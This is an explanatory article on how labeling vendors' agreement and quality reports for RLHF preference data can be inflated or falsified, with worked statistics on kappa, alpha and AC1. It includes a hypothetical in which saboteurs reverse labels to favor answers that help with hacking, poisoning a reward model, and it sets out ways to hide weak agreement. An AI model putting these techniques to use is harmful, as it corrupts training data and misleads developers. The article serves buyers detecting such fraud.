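# Falsified agreement statistics and quality reports from data-labeling vendors

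## What labeling vendors report about their own work

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. In a common task called preference comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as the people did. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People also write example answers for models to imitate and apply other kinds of labels, such as whether a message contains a threat.

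Developers buy much of this work from labeling vendors, companies that supply human labels, rankings or written examples for AI training. Silva's article for the Dutch research centre SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, uses only public sources and counts at least 30 intermediaries doing data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Vendors often deliver a quality report with the labels, summarizing how often annotators agreed, how much of the work a second person checked, and how reliable the annotators were. Buyers need such a report because they can tell little about quality from the labels alone. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data* points out that a file can have the right format, the right number of pairs and complete metadata even if the annotators clicked through to fill a quota. The report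 helps only if it is true, and a compromised vendor can falsify it. A vendor is compromised if its management, staff or systems work against the client, whether for money or to corrupt the data.

### One batch, from guidelines to delivery

Take an invented order as a running example: a developer buys 10,000 preference comparisons from a vendor.

The client developer first sets guidelines, often with the vendor's help, that tell annotators what makes one answer better than another, such as how to weigh a friendly answer with a small error against a curt but correct one. Digital Divide Data, a labeling company, describes projects that begin with designing the prompts and scoring criteria. Annotators then learn to apply the criteria in the same way, a step called calibration, before data collection starts. Claru, another vendor, admits annotators only after a test. For work on video quality,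 they must exceed 85% agreement with answers that experts have already settled, according to its *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains*.

The vendor's software then assigns comparisons to annotators. In the example, 9,000 comparisons go to one annotator each. The other 1,000 are double-labeled items, which go to two annotators each so that someone can compare their answers. The vendor therefore collects 11,000 labels to deliver 10,000, and it double-labels only a tenth of the batch because of the extra cost. A first-pass label is the answer an annotator submits before any review, discussion or correction.

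Some projects need labels too quickly for double labeling. When OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2, it wanted about 5,000 labels an hour with a delay of under 30 minutes. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* describes the check the vendor built on its own labelers instead. Trusted labelers created "golden" tasks with known answers, and the software mixed these, unmarked, into the ordinary work.

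A second person then reviews some of the finished items and accepts, corrects or rejects each one. The review rate is the share of delivered items that this person reportedly checked, and the pass rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer accepted. Sama, a large labeling company, describes a typical week in the documentation for its review tool, the *Sampling Portal*. On Friday a project manager filters for the week's tasks, inspects a random 10%, and approves the whole batch if the sample meets the standard in the service agreement. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* cautions that a small sample can give an imprecise error rate.

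When two annotators disagree, adjudication produces the single answer the client needs. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used it in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, their study of how research papers describe annotation. Two people independently recorded the details of each annotation task and then discussed their disagreements, and a third person ruled on any that remained. Before discussion, the two sets of answers matched 79.2% of the time. Adjudication leaves only one final label per item, so measuring agreement requires keeping the first-pass labels.

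Finally the vendor delivers a file of 10,000 final labels, with the quality report attached.

### What a quality report contains

Vendors' product descriptions give a fair picture of what they report. Appen's *Dashboards in Quality Flow Projects* describes an acceptance rate for each job (66% in its example), accuracy for each question, and trust, agreement and quality scores for each annotator. These annotator scores are reliability scores, which summarize how far a client should trust one person's labels. Appen also shows how its reviewers compare with one another. A seller on the marketplace run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists summary reports, audit logs and agreement figures among its deliverables. Claru promises reliability metrics with each weekly batch, "so clients can verify quality independently", but a client who receives only the metrics has nothing to check them against.

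Vendors usually report agreement either as a plain percentage or as a coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, that corrects for matches expected by chance. Digital Divide Data notes that two people choosing blindly between two answers would match half the time. Label Studio treats a coefficient below roughly 0.6 as a sign that annotators understood the task differently. It advises buyers to ask for scores task by task, since a batch average can hide a group of hard comparisons on which people consistently disagreed.

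*Evaluating AI Data Vendors*, a checklist for buyers from the labeling vendor iMerit, recommends writing minimum agreement scores and the frequency of sampling audits into the contract. This protects the client, but it also gives the vendor a financial reason to report a score above the minimum.

In the running example, the vendor's report has four figures and no counts. The right-hand column below shows what a trusting reader would assume.

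| The vendor's figure | Count, if the figure covers everything it seems to cover |
|---|---|
| 91% agreement | 910 of 1,000 double-labeled items |
| Cohen's kappa 0.82 | the same 1,000 items, corrected for chance |
| 20% of items reviewed | 2,000 of 10,000 items |
| 98% of reviewed items passed | 1,960 of 2,000 reviewed items |

Nothing in the report confirms that column. The vendor would also get 91% if it counted 455 matches among 500 items and left out the other 500. That would be selective reporting, in which a correctly calculated figure misleads by omission. If the vendor knew that the real result was 84% and reported 91%, the figure would be falsified. The arithmetic could also be correct even if the second annotator copied from the first, or if no person produced the labels in the log.

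Labeling vendors also often advertise percentages without the counts behind them. Sama's *RLHF Training Data for LLM Alignment* cites a "99% first-batch acceptance rate" without saying how many batches it covers. Nothing suggests the figure is wrong, but readers cannot check it.

### Why the vendor grades itself

The vendor writes the report because it holds the material for it. The annotators work for the vendor, often in the vendor's software, and the software produces the raw records: the item-by-item, person-by-person log of assignments, labels, changes and reviews. Sama markets a single place for annotation workflows, review management and reporting. HumanSignal's *For Frontier AI Labs* offers a similar bundle of rater pools, agreement tracking and several tiers of review. (HumanSignal is also the company behind Label Studio.)

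Whoever controls the software also controls small decisions about which reviews are counted. In Sama's portal, a user can delete a review sample before finalizing it, which erases all its feedback and returns the tasks to the pool for sampling. Finalizing the sample locks the feedback and sends the quality data to Sama's data warehouse. People delete drafts for ordinary reasons, but a developer who sees only the summary would not learn that a reviewer had started on a bad sample and discarded it.

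The vendor also has a lot to lose from a poor score. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, after which Appen cut costs by $13.5 million. Label Studio claims that review rates often fall under production pressure and that vendors rarely tell buyers. It gives no data, and its parent company sells a competing service, but vendors do have a clear incentive not to tell buyers. When work is subcontracted, the main vendor may itself be relying on someone else's figures. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines.

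Some arrangements give clients more ability to check the work. Scale AI's *Quality Tab* lets clients audit a random sample themselves, though the sample still comes from Scale AI's system. It also shows the numbers of reviews, acceptances and rejections, and keeps the response as it stood before the audit. A Sama worker in Nairobi told Arends that work for Meta ran entirely on Meta's software and that Sama tracked only time. If that is right, Meta had the logs and could have calculated its own figures.

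Owning the labeling tool doesn't help a company check the work if the tool keeps no edit history. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post by engineers at Qure.ai, describes an in-house transcription tool in which anyone could edit anything and each save overwrote the previous version. This had worked for three trusted colleagues but was no longer acceptable once the company was paying people by the batch.

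### Why a false report is a safety problem

A reward model learns from bad labels as readily as from good ones. Claru, which sells expert labeling and so has a commercial interest in this claim, cites research in which incorrect preference pairs pushed a reward model's judgments in the wrong direction rather than just adding noise. Digital Divide Data calls agreement between annotators the most direct early sign of whether labels reflect a real pattern.

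Suppose that honest annotators on the invented batch would agree 91% of the time, and that one group of annotators deliberately reverses 500 of the 10,000 labels. All 500 are among the 1,000 comparisons that involve requests for help with breaking into computers, and the reversed labels favor the answer that complies. If the vendor chose the double-labeled items at random, about 50 of them carry a reversed label, and an honest second annotator will contradict most of those. Overall agreement falls from 91% to about 87%, and agreement on the hacking comparisons falls to about 50%, no better than chance. The review pass rate would also fall, from 98% to about 93%, if the reviewer rejected all of the roughly 100 corrupted items among the 2,000 reviewed.

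Careless work also lowers agreement, since a person clicking at random agrees with a careful colleague only half the time. The developer would not know at first whether sabotage or carelessness was the cause, but it would have a reason to check the records before training on them. If the vendor reports 91% and 98% regardless of the real figures, the developer no longer has that reason.

The person who falsifies the report may not be the one who corrupted the labels. A manager who inflates a bad week's agreement figures to keep a contract could unknowingly hide sabotage.

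### How much researchers publish about annotation

Quality reports are private, so there is no public data on how complete they are. The closest large body of evidence is about academic papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the main publication venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics for papers from 2018 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation. They then used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers.

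Authors usually reported how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and the total number of items (86.0%). They much less often reported what a reader needs to judge the labels, describing annotator training for 18.7% of tasks and giving usable guidelines for 34.1%. For about three quarters of tasks, both before and after 2022, the researchers found no stated method of resolving disagreements. "Not reported" made up 55.7% of the entries for agreement measures in 2018–2021 and 48.3% in 2022–2025. These are shares of entries rather than tasks, because one task can list several measures. Both the agreement and the disagreement-resolution results include tasks with a single annotator, where no disagreement was possible.

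The extraction was imperfect, though it matched a human-made answer key about as well as two human readers matched each other. The keyword search may also have favored papers that take annotation seriously, in which case the true rates are lower. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that not mentioning a practice does not prove it was absent. A thin quality report from a vendor is likewise weak evidence of dishonesty, because a developer who asks for guidelines, counts and adjudication rules is asking for more than many published papers provide.

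### The state of the evidence on falsification

No one is publicly known to have proved that an AI labeling vendor falsified an agreement figure. The best available evidence concerns related problems, and includes the US fraud case over fabricated survey responses at the market-research companies Op4G and Slice, and press reports about quality control at Scale AI.

It is unclear how reassuring this is, because outsiders can examine so little. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, according to Silva. Even clients may lack records. iMerit describes an unnamed financial company whose vendor could not produce annotation logs for datasets only 18 months old. The company had to annotate critical data again and deployed three quarters late. Without the logs, nobody could have recalculated the vendor's original figures to check them.

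## How agreement between annotators is calculated

The vendor in the running example reports 91% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Both figures depend on one count, the number of double-labeled items on which two annotators chose the same answer. From here on, the invented batch has a single fixed set of true records, and in those records the annotators agreed less often than the vendor claims. Their first-pass labels on the 1,000 double-labeled comparisons were:

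| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 400 | 140 | 540 |
| First annotator chose B | 130 | 330 | 460 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that the annotators labeled the same way. Both annotators chose A on 400 comparisons and B on 330, so they agreed on 730 of 1,000, or 73%.

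Percent agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between tasks, because annotators who guess will sometimes match. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why the rate of chance agreement varies. Annotators who guess at random match less often when there are more options, half the time with two and a third of the time with three. They also match more often when one option is much more common than the others.

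Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). His coefficient is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The calculation of Pe assumes that each annotator picks at random but keeps their own overall share of As and Bs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

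In the example, the first annotator chose A 54% of the time and the second 53%. By chance, they would both choose A on 0.54 × 0.53 of the items and both choose B on 0.46 × 0.47, which adds up to 0.502. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.46, which means the annotators achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The same calculation turns 91% agreement into a kappa of 0.82, so the vendor's two figures are consistent. This is weak evidence that either figure is true, because when the two options are about equally common, anyone who makes up an agreement figure can get a matching kappa by doubling it and subtracting one.

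### Many annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa is meant for cases where the same two people label every item. A vendor with dozens of annotators will usually spread the double-labeled items over many pairs, so the "first annotator" and "second annotator" columns in its log each contain labels from many people. A vendor that reports a Cohen's kappa for such a batch should explain whether it treated each column as one person or calculated a kappa for each pair and averaged them. Artstein and Poesio recommend a coefficient built for more than two annotators instead of an average over pairs.

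The best known of these dates from 1971, when Fleiss, in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended kappa to designs in which every item gets the same number of labels but not necessarily from the same people. For an item with n labels, of which n_k are for option k, agreement is

P_i = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Fleiss' kappa measures observed agreement as the share of label pairs that match. If three annotators label an item and two of them choose A, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the item scores 1/3. The average over all items is Po. Chance agreement is calculated from everyone's labels pooled together, as Pe = Σ p_k², where p_k is option k's share of all labels. Kappa is then calculated from Po and Pe with the same formula as Cohen's. In the example, A has 1,070 of the 2,000 labels, so Pe is again 0.502 and Fleiss' kappa is again 0.46. The two kappas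 differ more when annotators choose the options at different rates, for instance when one chooses A much more often than the other.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and De is the disagreement expected by chance, which comes from pairing labels without regard to which item they belong to. Alpha for the example is also 0.46. Its advantage is flexibility. The software that Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, describes can calculate it for any number of annotators and with some labels missing. It therefore suits a batch in which some items have two labels, others have five, and a few annotators dropped out halfway. An item with only one label adds nothing, because there is no other label to compare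 it with. The 9,000 single-labeled comparisons in the example carry no information about agreement at all.

Alpha also works on ordered scales. Suppose annotators rate how much better one answer is than the other on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 express nearly the same opinion and ratings of 1 and 5 express opposite ones, but percent agreement counts both pairs simply as mismatches. One version of alpha uses squared differences, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) adds partial credit for near misses to Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators. Different weights give different results from the same labels, so a vendor using either method needs to state which weights it chose.

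In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) complained that having so many coefficients left researchers unsure which to use, and proposed alpha as the standard. For the invented batch, the choice of coefficient hardly matters, because there are only two options, both are common, and the annotators chose A at about the same rate.

### High agreement with a low kappa

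The coefficients behave differently when one label dominates. Suppose two annotators each choose A 95% of the time and agree on 90% of 1,000 items. They both choose A on 900, disagree on the other 100, and never both choose B. They would agree on 90.5% of the items by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

A vendor can report high agreement and a low kappa without having done anything wrong. Suppose two careful annotators check 1,000 messages for threats. They agree that 930 contain no threat and that 20 do, and they disagree on the other 50, with each flagging 25 that the other did not. Agreement is 95%, but kappa is only 0.42, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when threats are this rare. If threats had made up half of the set, the same 95% would have given a kappa of 0.90. The low kappa still reflects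 disagreement about which messages contain threats, since both annotators flagged only 20 of the 70 messages that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how the vendor defines the categories. Suppose the 1,000 lopsided items above, for which kappa is −0.05, were comparisons between a new model and an old one, and A meant the new model. If the software had shown the new model's answer on the left half the time, the vendor could instead record each choice as "left" or "right". The annotators' choices and the 90% agreement would be the same, but left and right would be equally common, so kappa would be 0.80. Both values are correct, but the lower one shows that, apart from a shared preference for the new model, the annotators did not agree on when the old one was better.

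Statisticians call a low kappa beside high agreement the kappa paradox, and the statistician Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, to avoid it. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet blamed the way kappa estimates chance agreement. AC1 keeps the rest of the formula and changes only that estimate:

Pe = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

where K is the number of options and p_k is each option's average share. This value can never exceed 0.5. For the lopsided items it is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.89.

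The argument for AC1 is that 90% agreement should not look worse than guessing, and that a few rare labels should not decide the whole score. But there are also good reasons not to rely on it. In the lopsided example, the annotators never agreed on a B, so if B marks the threats, a score of 0.89 hides the most important failure in the batch. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that AC1 is not comparable with kappa, so the usual labels for kappa scores do not apply.

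A vendor can also raise AC1 without falsifying any labels, by adding an option that nobody uses. On the honest batch AC1 is 0.46, like the other coefficients. If the vendor's form had included a "tie" button that nobody pressed, the formula would count three options instead of two, and AC1 would rise to 0.64. Both kappas and alpha would stay the same. Artstein and Poesio describe the same weakness in S, an older coefficient that treats all options as equally likely. AC1 is reasonable as a second figure for rare labels, alongside kappa and the full table of counts, but a client can learn very little from an unnamed "agreement coefficient" of 0.89.

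### Agreement and correctness

Agreement measures whether annotators gave the same answer, which may be the wrong one. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice and so tell the same mistaken story.

If every comparison in the example has a right answer, each of the 270 disagreements contains exactly one wrong label, so at least 13.5% of the 2,000 labels are wrong. Any or all of the 730 matches could also be wrong. If the two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 73% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time, and 91% would imply about 95%. Those estimates don't hold when annotators tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if annotators get tired of hard comparisons and all start choosing the longer answer, their agreement on those comparisons rises to 100%, whether or not the longer answer is better.

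For the same reason, a compromised vendor may not need to falsify anything. If its managers instruct every annotator to prefer answers that comply with dangerous requests, the annotators will agree with one another, and the vendor can truthfully report a high kappa. Only someone who compares the labels with the client's guidelines, or with answers from people outside the vendor, will notice the problem.

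Low agreement can also come from good work. Artstein and Poesio argue that when annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labeling scheme doesn't suit the data. That fits tasks with a correct answer better than it fits preference comparisons. Conscientious annotators can weigh a friendly tone against a small error differently, and guidelines settle only some of these cases.

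Annotators can reasonably disagree even on factual tasks. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) asked people to decide whether news articles supported claims written by a language model. They reviewed the disagreements and attributed some to annotation errors and others to reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. They suggest that future studies might record the distribution of annotators' judgments as well as a single label.

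### Published agreement levels

Early papers on preference data reported agreement far below 91%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports agreement of about 73% among the labelers who produced the training data and about 77% among a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Anthropic the same year, reports average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the choices were evenly split, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.26 to 0.55. The invented batch, with 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.46, falls within this range.

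Two more recent studies of other kinds of evaluation work also reported Krippendorff's alpha. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had 16 volunteers with AI research backgrounds score published reports from 0 to 3 for how fully they described evaluations of a model's social impact. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) asked three experienced dermatologists to check skin photographs for duplicates, irrelevant pictures and wrong diagnoses.

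| Study | What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Whether two photographs are near duplicates | 0.91 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Detail in reports published after a model's release | 0.83 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Detail in reports published with a model's release | 0.75 |
| Gröger and colleagues | Whether a photograph belongs in the collection | 0.60 |
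| Metropolitansky and Larson | Whether news articles support a claim | 0.49 |
| Gröger and colleagues | Whether the diagnosis is clearly wrong | 0.42 |

In the dermatology study, the same three people produced an alpha of 0.91 for duplicates and 0.42 for wrong diagnoses. Duplicates are easier to recognize, so the lower figure doesn't mean the three became careless. The alpha of 0.60 for irrelevant photographs is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.85, which Gröger and colleagues attribute to how few such photographs there were. The same kind of imbalance lowers kappa in the threat example. The experts' majority view matched the crowdworkers' labels on 96% of the checked items for duplicates and irrelevant photographs, but on only 67% for wrong diagnoses.

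Metropolitansky and Larson got an alpha of 0.49 from carefully chosen annotators. They screened six candidates on 42 claims, kept four, gave them detailed feedback, and added one of themselves as a fifth annotator. Annotators could also mark a claim as uncertain. Alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims that nobody marked and 0.38 on the rest. A vendor could cheaply collect the same uncertainty marks, which would help a client tell hard items from poor work.

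Reuel and colleagues reported plain agreement as well as alpha. Two annotators gave the same score on 333 of 390 items (85.4%) and scores within one point of each other on 96.2%. Only two items had the largest possible gap of three points. The alphas were calculated for an ordered scale, so they are not directly comparable with a kappa for A-or-B choices.

Compared with the published figures, a reported 91% on preference comparisons is unusually high, and the client has good reason to ask how the vendor got it. The figure is not evidence of fraud by itself, because annotators would easily reach 91% if one answer in most pairs were obviously broken, or if the client's guidelines covered nearly every hard case. The published figures are also too few, and come from tasks too varied, to estimate how often an honest vendor would reach 91%. They do show that the 73% in the true records was normal,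 so the vendor would not have needed to hide it from a client who knew what preference data usually looks like.

### What a pass mark can establish

Many clients will not know that, and will compare a coefficient with a conventional threshold instead. By the usual convention, 0.8 or higher is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable, and anything lower is suspect. On evenly split A-or-B choices, a kappa of 0.67 requires about 84% agreement and 0.8 requires 90%. The vendor's claimed 91% just passes the higher threshold. The true 0.46 fails both, although it counts as "moderate" on a rival scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their bands were arbitrary.

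Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a 1980 comment by Krippendorff about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by hand. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. Computational linguists adopted kappa, along with the thresholds, after Carletta (1996) argued for it in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. In 2008, Carletta and Reidsma argued that the 0.8 rule is irrelevant to data for training a classifier.

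They tested this on simulated data with known true labels. They created 3,000 examples with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. They then measured its accuracy on the remaining 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1, and for links of different strengths between the examples' features and their labels.

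When the mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was misleadingly high because the test labels had the same bias. This happened even at kappas above 0.8 if the link between features and labels was weak, but only below about 0.55 if the link was very strong.

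The experiment was small and artificial, and a reward model is far more complicated than this network, so the results do not establish a safe kappa for preference data. But the main lesson should still apply. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, while a model can learn a consistent error. A single coefficient does not distinguish between the two, so a batch with a kappa of 0.46 and scattered disagreements may be more useful for training than one with a kappa of 0.82 and a consistent bias.

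Reidsma and Carletta recommend examining the disagreements. One of their tests looks for a statistical link between the two annotators' labels on disputed items, but this doesn't work with only two options, because if one annotator chose A, the other must have chosen B. A simpler check is whether one column of annotators chose A more often on the disputed items. In the true records the split was 140 to 130, so neither column clearly favored A. Breaking agreement down by topic is more informative.

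In the earlier sabotage example, annotators reverse 500 labels to favor answers that help with breaking into computers. If honest annotators would have agreed 91% of the time, the sabotaged batch still has a kappa of about 0.74 and passes the 0.67 mark. If they would have agreed a more realistic 73% of the time, overall agreement falls only to about 71%, a drop small enough to be due to chance in which items the vendor double-labeled. On the roughly 100 double-labeled hacking comparisons, however, agreement falls from 73% to about 50%.

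## Agreement raised by choosing what to count

The vendor in the running example can raise its reported agreement from 73% to 91% without changing a single label. In the true records, the annotators agreed on 730 of the 1,000 double-labeled comparisons. If the vendor leaves out 200 of the 270 disagreements, 730 of the remaining 800 items match, which gives the 91% agreement and Cohen's kappa of 0.82 in its report. Every remaining label is true and the arithmetic is correct, but the report omits the number of items in the calculation. A client who knew that the vendor had double-labeled 1,000 comparisons and saw "800" beside the percentage would ask about the other 200.

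The omission also hides a problem in the 9,000 comparisons that only one person labeled. The vendor cannot tell which of them are as contentious as the 200. If a fifth are, the client will train on about 1,800 contentious comparisons.

### Error, selective reporting and falsification

Whether the 91% is dishonest depends on what the vendor wrote about it and what its staff knew. In an honest error, the person who produced the figure believes it. Selective reporting misleads by omission, while a falsified figure is one that its maker knows to be false. The same 91% could be any of these:

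| What happened to the 200 disagreements | What the vendor wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They were awaiting adjudication, and nobody noticed that the script counted only finished items | "91% agreement" | Honest error |
| A manager removed them | "91% agreement" | Selective reporting |
| A manager removed them | "91% agreement on all 1,000 double-labeled items" | Falsified figure |
| A manager removed them | "73% on all 1,000 items, 91% after removing 200 disagreements" | Accurate report |

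Selective reporting can be as dishonest as falsification. A manager who writes only "91% agreement", expecting the client to assume that the figure covers every double-labeled item, intends to deceive the client just as a manager who invents the figure does. The deception is harder for the client to prove, because the vendor can reply that it never claimed to have counted every item. A contract that defines agreement as covering all double-labeled items rules out that defense.

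US rules on federally funded health research cover recklessness, which falls between honest error and deliberate falsification. The rules were not written for labeling vendors, but the distinction is useful. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services, excludes honest error and differences of opinion from misconduct, according to the law firm Duane Morris. It includes reckless acts, which the legal news site Mondaq describes as done "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. By that standard, an analyst who doesn't know that the script skips unfinished items has made an error, but a manager who knew of the fault and sent out the figure anyway has been reckless.

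### Removing ambiguous items

Ambiguity alone can't produce 91%, although the vendor might say that the 200 comparisons were ambiguous and had no right answer, and some probably were. Even if both annotators had guessed on all 200, they would have matched on about 100 of them by luck. Removing those 200 items would leave about 630 matches among 800, or 79%. The vendor reached 91% only because it removed disagreements and kept every match, so the question to ask is how many of the excluded items were matches. If none were, the vendor chose which items to exclude by their labels.

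A fairer method is to let annotators mark unclear items before anyone compares their answers, as Metropolitansky and Larson did.

*Beyond the Keyword* (2026) openly reports how leaving out items raises agreement. Two annotators independently sorted 1,000 Arabic posts by the type of anxiety or other content they expressed, with a kappa of 0.378. Much of the confusion involved a leftover category for posts that fit nowhere else. On the 513 posts that both annotators placed in other categories, kappa was 0.514. The study gives the number of posts beside each value and uses the higher one to locate the disagreement, not to estimate agreement. A vendor that reported only the 0.514 would be hiding the exclusion of nearly half the posts.

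### Removing annotators

A vendor should remove an annotator who chooses A every two seconds or repeatedly fails hidden questions with known answers. Neither sign depends on whether the annotator agreed with colleagues. The vendor also has to deal with the labels already submitted, which *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends having redone. Suppose a spammer labeled a tenth of the invented batch, and the vendor dropped this person from the agreement calculation but not from the delivery. About 900 single-labeled comparisons would still carry spam labels, and the agreement figure would overstate the quality of the workforce that labeled the batch.

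Removing annotators because they disagreed is much harder to defend, since it raises agreement even when nobody is at fault. Suppose 20 equally careful annotators share the 1,000 double-labeled comparisons, with about 100 each. Some will have low agreement by chance. If the vendor drops the four with the lowest agreement, along with every item they labeled, overall agreement rises from 73% to about 76%, although the remaining 16 are no more careful than the four it dropped.

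Sometimes a new annotator sees the task differently from the others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement among three experienced annotators on whether a text contained stigma was 62%. In the next round, a new annotator replaced one of the three, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or may have noticed stigma that the others had learned to overlook. The only way to tell is to check the disputed items against the guidelines. The study gives results for each round and each pair of annotators, so readers can see where the drop came from. A client can ask a vendor how many people worked on the delivery, how many were included in the agreement figure, and when and why each of the others was removed.

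### Merging categories

Suppose the client had instead asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose also that two annotators rated 1,000 answers, giving the same rating to 500 and ratings one point apart to another 410. The vendor can choose any of four cutoffs to divide the ratings into "bad" and "good".

| Ratings counted as "bad" | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No merging, all five ratings kept | 50% | 0.37 |
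| 1 | 87% | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 83% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 1 to 4 | 80% | 0.40 |

A vendor that tries all four cuts and reports the best can claim a kappa of 0.80. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) states the general result in its title. For the older coefficient S, *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that at least one merger always raises the value. Merging categories that annotators often confused raises it.

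*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) found the same pattern in real data. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Merging the study's three classes into two raised Krippendorff's alpha by only 0.006 in the batch with the best agreement but by 0.108 in a weaker one. Annotators in the weaker batch could agree that part of an argument was missing, but not on which part.

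Merging categories is reasonable if the client will use only the merged labels. The plain kappa of 0.37 also understates agreement in the invented ratings; a weighted kappa using squared differences gives 0.76 on the full scale. But 180 of the 500 disagreements were between 4 and 5, and a client who trains a reward model on all five ratings needs to know that. The missing definition is the list of categories the annotators saw and the list used in the calculation.

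### Averaging away a weak batch or class

An average can hide a bad batch if small batches count as much as large ones. Suppose the 1,000 double-labeled comparisons came in four batches. The annotators agreed on 90 items in each of three batches of 100, and on 460 items, or 66%, in a batch of 700. Overall agreement is still 73%, but the average of the four percentages is 84%. A reader who also has the number of items in each batch can calculate the overall figure.

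Agreement can vary widely between batches even in careful work. In the enthymeme study, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 under the same guidelines, mostly because different people labeled different batches. The best batch had 91.0% agreement on 185 items, so a vendor with those records could report 91% by mentioning only that batch.

An average over classes can hide poor agreement on a rare but important label. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages checked for threats, the annotators agreed on 95% of messages. Between them, they applied 1,910 "no threat" labels, of which 97% matched, and 90 "threat" labels, of which only 40 (44%) matched. When there are three or more categories, Warrens (2014) considers a separate coefficient for each more informative than one overall kappa. Kunilovskaya and colleagues publish such a breakdown for their annotation of research papers. Their alpha averages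 0.585, but it is above 0.8 for fields such as annotators' pay and negative for nation of origin, which came up too rarely in the papers for a stable estimate. A client needs each class's count, agreement and weight in the average.

### Pilots and changes of coefficient

A pilot is a small trial that tests the guidelines before production. Klie and colleagues note that the annotators in a pilot are often project managers or experts, who may rely on knowledge that ordinary annotators lack. If two trainers agree on 91 of 100 pilot items, the client can infer little about agreement among dozens of newly hired people working to a quota. Agreement can also be lower in a pilot than in production, since Klie and colleagues recommend filling the pilot with difficult cases. To tell a pilot figure from a production figure, the client needs the labeling dates, the number of items and the annotators'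 identifiers.

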